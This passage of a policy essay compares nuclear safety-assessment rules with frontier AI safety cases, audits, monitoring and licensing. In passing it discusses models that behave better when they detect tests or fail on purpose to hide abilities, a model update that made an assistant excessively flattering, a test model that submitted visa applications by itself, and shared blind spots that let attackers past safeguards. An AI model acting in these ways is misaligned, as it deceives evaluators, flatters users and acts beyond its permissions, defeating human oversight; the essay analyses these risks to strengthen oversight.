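Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures are shared by all three, perhaps because none of them recognises a request written in a certain code. The shared failure occurs once in 1,000 attempts:

10,000 × 0.001 = 10 successes a year.

The remaining independent failures add less than 0.01. Each safeguard still fails 1 time in 100 when tested alone, but the combined result is a thousand times worse than if all failures were independent. A fourth safeguard with the same blind spot would still leave the figure at about 10.

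Reactor analysts call the shared fraction the beta factor, and they look for its causes, such as pumps from the same manufacturer or cables that run through the same room. AI safeguards have no accepted beta factor. They may also share causes of failure, for example when developers train a model and its filter on similar examples. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers typically use one frontier AI agent to monitor another. If the two are closely related, they may miss the same things. A check on a customer's identity is less likely to share that weakness.

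The yearly average also hides sudden surges in successful attempts to get past an AI system's safeguards. A pump failure in one reactor does not cause pumps in other reactors to fail, but people who find a way past the safeguards can publish it. A developer might see no successful attempts for months and then thousands in a week.

However, developers can easily collect some of the missing data. They can run the same million attacks against every safeguard and count how often several fail at once, whereas nuclear operators can't repeatedly melt reactor cores as a test. This would give a usable estimate for known attacks, but it would be much less informative about new ones.

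### Accidents and deliberate attacks

The IAEA deals with theft and sabotage mainly in its separate Nuclear Security Series. GSR Part 4 is mostly about equipment faults, human error and natural hazards. Unlike an earthquake, whose frequency geologists can estimate, an attacker looks for the weakest point and will try again after failing.

Misuse, by contrast, is at the centre of most AI safety cases. Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate, despite efforts to combine them. They add that a "national security safety case" would surprise safety engineers. Separating safety from security makes little sense for a public AI service, where an attacker may be a customer using the product in the ordinary way.

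AI developers may therefore have more to learn from nuclear security on this point. Governments define a "design basis threat", which describes the attackers a nuclear site must withstand, including their numbers, skills and equipment. An AI safety case could likewise state, for instance, that the safeguards must hold against a small group with some biology training and six months to work. Reviewers could then test that claim without guessing how often such a group will appear. However, nuclear authorities keep these descriptions secret, and a company that published its own in full would show attackers what it had not prepared for.

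### Models that recognise tests

Under Requirement 18, analysts must verify and validate the computer codes they use. Verification checks that a code correctly carries out the intended calculation. Validation compares the code's predictions with results from experiments or a real plant, to see whether the code represents the real system well enough.

AI evaluations have a similar role to these codes, because developers use them to predict how a model will behave once deployed. Developers ought to validate them in the same way. Existing evaluations have ordinary weaknesses, such as results that change with small differences in wording. The model may also detect that it is being tested, a problem that no reactor code has.

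Ziosi and colleagues warn that increasingly capable systems might make assessments less accurate, particularly when the systems act as agents. If a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, good results don't show how it behaves otherwise. Emissions tests had the same problem with Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected the tests and cut pollution while they lasted. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the exhaust on the road.

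A model that suspects it is being tested might still behave as usual. It might also suspect a test just as often in real use, in which case the evaluation could be a fair guide. Developers need to know whether behaviour differs between tests and real use, so they have to compare the two, as the Volkswagen researchers did. The problem is less serious for inability arguments, although a model that suspected a test could fail on purpose to hide an ability.

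Monitoring during use would supply the comparison, but it is becoming less dependable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in the AISI technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. By the standard of Requirement 18, an evaluation of a frontier model's intentions is currently closer to an unvalidated code than to a validated one.

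### How nuclear assessors handle new designs and buried waste

Nuclear assessors have faced missing data too. Paragraph 4.29 of GSR Part 4 requires an operator whose design goes beyond current practice to show through research, analysis and testing that the design meets the safety requirements, and then to monitor it in operation. The IAEA's draft guide DS537, *Safety Demonstration of Innovative Technology in Nuclear Power Plants*, expands on this requirement for new kinds of reactor. The likely gaps it lists include poorly understood phenomena, computer codes without enough validation, little operating experience and few applicable standards. Most of these gaps would also exist for a frontier AI model.

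The guide draws on an existing reactor design rule that calls for "performance tests with specific acceptance criteria" when a feature is unproven. An AI developer could follow that rule today by publishing its acceptance criteria before testing. The draft also says that novelty does not weaken the requirements of GSR Part 4.

New reactors are still easier to assess than new AI models. Engineers can study a new coolant in a small test rig and use physical laws to predict how it will behave at full size. Results from a small AI model are a less reliable guide to a larger one, which sometimes has abilities the smaller model did not have. A reactor developer may also spend years on experiments before starting the reactor, while AI companies often release new models months apart.

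Waste disposal may be the closer parallel. A repository for highly radioactive waste has to work for many thousands of years, so nobody can test it over its full life, and calculations about the distant future are very uncertain. Paragraph 4.44 therefore calls for assessors to supplement these calculations with several lines of reasoning. Geologists have studied Oklo in Gabon, for example, where natural nuclear reactions took place in uranium ore about two billion years ago, to see how far the radioactive products moved through the rock.

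A developer could likewise combine ability tests, studies of a model's inner workings, limits on what the model can access, and records from earlier use. Agreement among these sources would be more convincing than any one result, as long as they do not share a weakness. For example, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so studies of its inner workings that use only data from such tests add less evidence than they seem to. Limits on access help most with this problem because they work the same way whether or not the model detects that it is being observed.

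## Who checks the assessment and when it must be redone

An operator has an interest in finding its own plant safe, so GSR Part 4 requires two separate checks of the operator's safety analysis. The analysis also goes out of date when the plant changes, so the standard requires reviews for as long as the facility could cause harm. AI developers have begun to arrange outside checks, mostly around the time of release and on terms they choose.

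### Two separate checks

Under Requirement 3, the operating organization is responsible for the safety assessment even if consultants do most of the calculations. The people who independently verify it under Requirement 21 may work for the same company. They review the whole assessment for omissions and spot-check in detail the parts that matter most to the risk.

Paragraph 4.71 forbids the operator from counting the regulator's later review as this independent verification. Otherwise an operator could submit a careless analysis, wait for the regulator to find the mistakes, and call the corrected version verified.

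For AI, Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which the developer writes a safety case, someone inside or outside the company reviews it, and a decision-maker such as the board or a regulator acts on it. They note that a regulator sometimes both reviews and decides. Combining the roles saves effort but leaves only one check unless the developer also arranges its own.

Developers publish much of their evidence in system cards, which accompany a new model and describe its tests and safeguards. The cards often include results from outside testers such as METR or AISI. These testers usually examine a few hazards, for a limited time and with whatever access the developer grants. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days for some evaluations, when they had previously had several months. This testing resembles the spot checks under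 Requirement 21, but without the overall review.

Outside access has since widened. Nolan reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026) that Anthropic gave outside evaluators permanent access to its safety practices in September 2026. The same month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Deadlines followed in December, when each company agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to Stan in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). By the end of January 2027, each company should also have minimum internal standards for its technical controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent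 board committee to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

An auditor whom the company chooses and pays could satisfy Requirement 21 if the auditor is competent and looks at the whole assessment, but could not replace the regulator. Evaluators embedded in the company have a similar limitation. They resemble the resident inspectors whom the NRC stations at US nuclear power plants, but those inspectors work for the regulator, and the plant's operator cannot send them away.

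The companies may also influence the standards that auditors apply. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes a plan by the three companies to launch a standards body without government oversight.

### Thirteen stages in the life of a facility

Under paragraph 2.3, an operator must satisfy the regulator before building a facility and again before bringing it into service. Paragraph 1.8 lists 13 stages at which designers, operators and regulators carry out, update or use the assessment. Requirement 12 extends the assessment to every stage with possible radiation risks. The table groups the 13 stages and gives rough AI counterparts.

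| Stages in GSR Part 4 | AI counterpart | What developers usually do now |
|---|---|---|
| Site evaluation; design | Planning a training run | Forecast abilities; rarely make a full safety case |
| Construction | Training | Run some tests on unfinished versions |
| Commissioning | Testing and first internal use | Test for dangerous abilities, sometimes after staff have begun using the model |
| Start of operation | Release | Carry out the main assessment and publish a system card |
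| Normal operation | Use by customers | Monitor for misuse and investigate incidents |
| Modification | Updates and new tools | Reassess major versions; treat smaller changes less consistently |
| Periodic review; life extension | Keeping an older model in service | Reassess at intervals under some frameworks and codes |
| Change of ownership or management | Sale or transfer of the model | No established practice |
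| Decommissioning; closure of a waste repository; clearance of a site | Withdrawal | Switch off a hosted model; no equivalent for published weights |

AI developers do the least safety assessment at the start of a project, which is the stage where nuclear regulators can have the most effect on a reactor. Moving a pipe on a reactor drawing is cheap, but moving it after construction may cost millions. Similarly, an AI developer that has paid for a large training run will be under pressure to use the resulting model.

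A safety case written before training could not show much about the model's abilities, because there would be no finished model to test. It could still state what the developer will test during training, how the developer will contain the model, and which results would make the developer stop training. A regulator could then hold the developer to those commitments.

Smaller changes are a weak point too. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI later explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its formal tests had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The harm was mostly modest and OpenAI could reverse the change, but neither would necessarily be true of an update that made a model better at cyberattacks.

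### What triggers a new assessment

An assessment cannot by itself achieve safety (GSR Part 4, para. 5.2), because its assumptions can stop being true. For example, an AI safety case that assumes a monitor reviews every conversation would not apply to a service that runs the model without the monitor.

Operators find out whether assumptions hold partly from experience. Requirement 19 tells them to collect and assess data on matters such as incidents, human errors and the performance of safety systems. At complex facilities they choose a set of performance indicators in advance. Requirement 24 then has them review and update the assessment. Paragraph 5.10 calls for review at fixed intervals, and sooner if any of these occurs:

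- a change that could significantly affect safety
- an important advance in knowledge
- a significant incident or a concern raised by the regulator
- a significant change to the computer codes or data behind the analysis

For AI, the last item clearly corresponds to discovering that an evaluation was faulty. Whatever prompts the review, the facility may continue operating only if the reassessment shows that its safety measures are still adequate.

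Power reactors usually have a full periodic safety review every ten years. According to a draft IAEA guide (2025), reviewers compare the plant with current safety standards and look at the cumulative effects of ageing and modifications. These reviews supplement the routine and special ones. An AI model could also need full periodic reviews in addition to routine and special ones, because twenty small updates might each pass a quick check but together produce a system quite different from the one the developer originally assessed.

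*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, proposes software to manage this, using a method from self-driving cars. The developer writes the safety case in a form that a computer can partly check, and attaches measurable indicators to important claims. If an indicator passes its limit, the system flags the claims that depend on it, and people decide whether to repair the argument, add a safeguard or restrict the model. In a safety case about cyberattacks, an indicator could be the best score anyone has obtained from the model with publicly available tools.

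Cârlan and colleagues demonstrate the idea on Goemans and colleagues' safety case template for cyberattacks. They acknowledge that the original argument must still be right, because automatic updates would not fix a poor one. Indicators also miss anything nobody thought to measure. No frontier developer appears to run such a system in full.

Regulators have adopted a simpler version. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary way for companies to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, requires a report on each model that could pose systemic risks. The company must update the report when it has reason to think its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. Possible triggers include further training, new tools, serious incidents, and findings that undermine the earlier tests. If the company makes the change deliberately, it must finish updating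 the report before customers receive the new version. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when nothing has changed.

This is probably the closest match in AI regulation to paragraph 5.10. The code is looser on verification. Companies must use qualified independent evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or they searched early and found nobody suitable. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty. The second exception is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but a nuclear operator that could not find a verifier would have to wait.

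### What the law requires in December 2026

California's SB 53 was the first of three similar state laws. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the means to verify the companies' claims. The report also finds that California still needs a stronger system of evaluation and fuller reporting of serious incidents.

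| Measure | Status | Who checks the developer's assessment | Government approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developer discloses any use of outside evaluators | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | No annual independent audit | Not required |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 2027 | Independent auditor every year from 2028 | Not required |
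| EU AI Act and code of practice | Act in force; code voluntary | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Not required, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed in Congress | New federal regulator | Required for advanced models |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | Government evaluators inside companies | Government could block dangerous models |

The laws set different deadlines for reporting safety incidents. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, while New York will allow 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). California also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Illinois has the strongest verification requirement. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison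 Foerster, 2026) notes that its law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits.

A developer could train, release and replace a model between two annual audits, so an audit may come too late for that model. The auditor could still establish whether the developer followed its procedures, which makes the audit closer to Requirement 22, on managing the assessment process, than to Requirement 21, on verifying each assessment.

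Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closer of the two federal proposals to nuclear licensing because it would require developers to get approval first. The SAFE AI Act would place evaluators in companies on the government's behalf, making them more like the NRC's resident inspectors. Hashim and colleagues report that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

Britain has a nuclear regulator that can refuse permission to operate, but no comparable law for frontier AI. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps:

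- definitions of acceptable harm and risk
- legal powers of access to models
- independent verification of safety claims
- controls on training, containment and internal use before release
- evidence of safety before release
- mandatory incident reporting
- powers to restrict or halt deployment
- safeguards for irreversible release
- liability and redress
- protection for whistleblowers

Most of these match something in GSR Part 4 or the regulation around it, although this does not show that they were borrowed from there. AISI tests models so thoroughly that the gap in verification is easy to miss. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release. Nor does it guarantee that anyone will act if AISI's findings differ from the company's, whereas in the nuclear system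 such a disagreement would stop the plant from starting.

The committee also wants a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, which would partly serve the purpose of Requirement 3 by making clear who is responsible for a failure. The duty would be hard to enforce because most leading developers are American or Chinese. A reactor stands in one country, whose regulator can inspect it and order its shutdown. A British regulator could restrict the sale of a foreign model in Britain but could not stop the developer from training it or using it elsewhere.

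### Permission to operate

Nuclear reviews matter because a regulator can refuse approval. In June 2026 a US executive order created a voluntary review of up to 30 days for some frontier models, but gave the government no authority to approve or block them (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The informal licensing that Conner described in October gave officials more influence, but a developer that disagrees with an informal decision has little to appeal against.

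Other countries have similar gaps. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from an organisation based in China, assesses the readiness of 24 countries from public information. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for controlling deployment, and fewer than 30% had them for incident reporting. A country with unpublished arrangements would score too low, but such arrangements would do little to reassure the public.

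Part of the explanation is historical. A speaker in a House of Lords debate observed that early nuclear innovation took place in government laboratories, while AI innovation happens in private companies (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Governments already employed many of the experts when they licensed the first civil reactors, but AI regulators have to compete for experts with the companies they would regulate.

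### Internal use and irreversible release

Most AI rules take effect when a developer releases a model, but a model can do harm earlier. In October 2026, a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a US State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The incident prompted the first action of the Super Intelligence Force, the US government's AI task force. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) says the task force told AI companies to report rogue behaviour by their models.

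GSR Part 4 handles this problem better than most AI rules because it bases its assessment stages on the hazard. An operator sells no electricity while loading a reactor's first fuel, but the fuel is already dangerous, so the operator needs an adequate assessment by then. For AI, the equivalent would be when a model first gets access to the internet, to sensitive company systems or to the training of its successor. Developers could require an assessment at that point whether or not they planned to sell the model.

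The gap matters more as companies keep strong models for their own use. Customers and outside researchers never see those models, so they cannot find faults the developer missed. The developer would have to record its own operating experience, and a regulator would need access to those records.

Published weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, cause the opposite difficulty. Anyone who has downloaded them can keep copies, remove the model's safeguards and give it new tools. The developer can still reassess the model, but paragraph 5.10 relies on being able to stop operation if the result is bad, and nobody can do that once the weights are public. About the only responses left are warnings and defensive software updates.

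The nearest nuclear comparison to publishing a model's weights is closing a waste repository, because the operator has to show in advance that the site will remain safe without anyone managing it. Engineers could still dig up the waste at great expense, but a developer cannot recall published weights. Publishing weights therefore calls for a stronger safety case than offering the same model through a hosted service. The World Internet Conference recommends dangerous-capability tests before deployment when harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, along with options for rollback and shutdown. Publishing the weights rules out rollback and shutdown, so the developer has to rely more on the tests. A developer could also offer the model as a hosted service first and publish the weights only after some months of experience.

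### Reviewing models that change every few weeks

British regulators took about five years to assess the reactor design now under construction at Hinkley Point C. No AI company would wait that long, and the evidence would be too old to be useful by the end. Even a twelve-week assessment would fall behind if the developer changed the model every three weeks, because the version they assessed would be four changes old when the assessors finished.

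GSR Part 4 sets no minimum length for a review, and nuclear regulators do not examine every modification in advance. Under US rules, a reactor operator screens each proposed change against eight criteria, such as whether it would more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident or make a new type of accident possible. If the change meets none of the criteria, the operator may make it without the NRC's prior approval.

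An AI regulator could agree on similar criteria with a developer. Access to a new tool or a marked rise in a cyberattack score would require a fresh assessment, but a correction to the model's spelling would not. In the sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues, the developer must write a new case once later improvements to the model have used up the allowance made for them. The GPT-4o update shows that such screening can miss a significant change that looks minor. Developers would therefore need to release changes to a few users first and be able to reverse them quickly.

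Regulators could also give permission in stages. Reactor operators load fuel, start a chain reaction at very low power and raise the power step by step, with tests along the way. An AI developer could move from isolated testing to limited internal use, then to a small group of customers and finally to general release. Each stage would produce evidence for deciding whether to allow the next, and most would take days or weeks. This would delay the developer somewhat, but much less than having to prove everything before the first use.

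This depends on having enough reviewers who can work at that speed. Buhl and colleagues list the capacity to review safety cases among the main unsolved problems, for companies as well as regulators. Without enough reviewers, a regulator would either hold up harmless models or approve dangerous ones with little scrutiny.

### The cost of licensing

Critics of licensing fear that it would slow useful work. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, wrote that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America", according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Delay harms people if a model would have helped doctors or found software flaws before criminals did. Critics can also cite nuclear power, whose regulatory burden is disputed.

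Licensing could also protect large companies from competition. An assessment that cost $5 million would take 1% of annual revenue at a company earning $500 million, but 50% at a company earning $10 million. Large companies can afford compliance departments, and they are better placed to shape the rules. Some of them now support regulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the pace of development. As Anthropic's chief executive, he has a commercial interest in rules that his company already partly follows, although they would also restrict it.

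California and New York reduce the burden on small companies by imposing their main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But revenue is a poor measure of hazard, and a small company could train a model that designs viruses. Under the graded approach, company size would not matter. Most small developers would have to prove little because their models could do little harm, and the few with dangerous models would need the same permission as anyone else.
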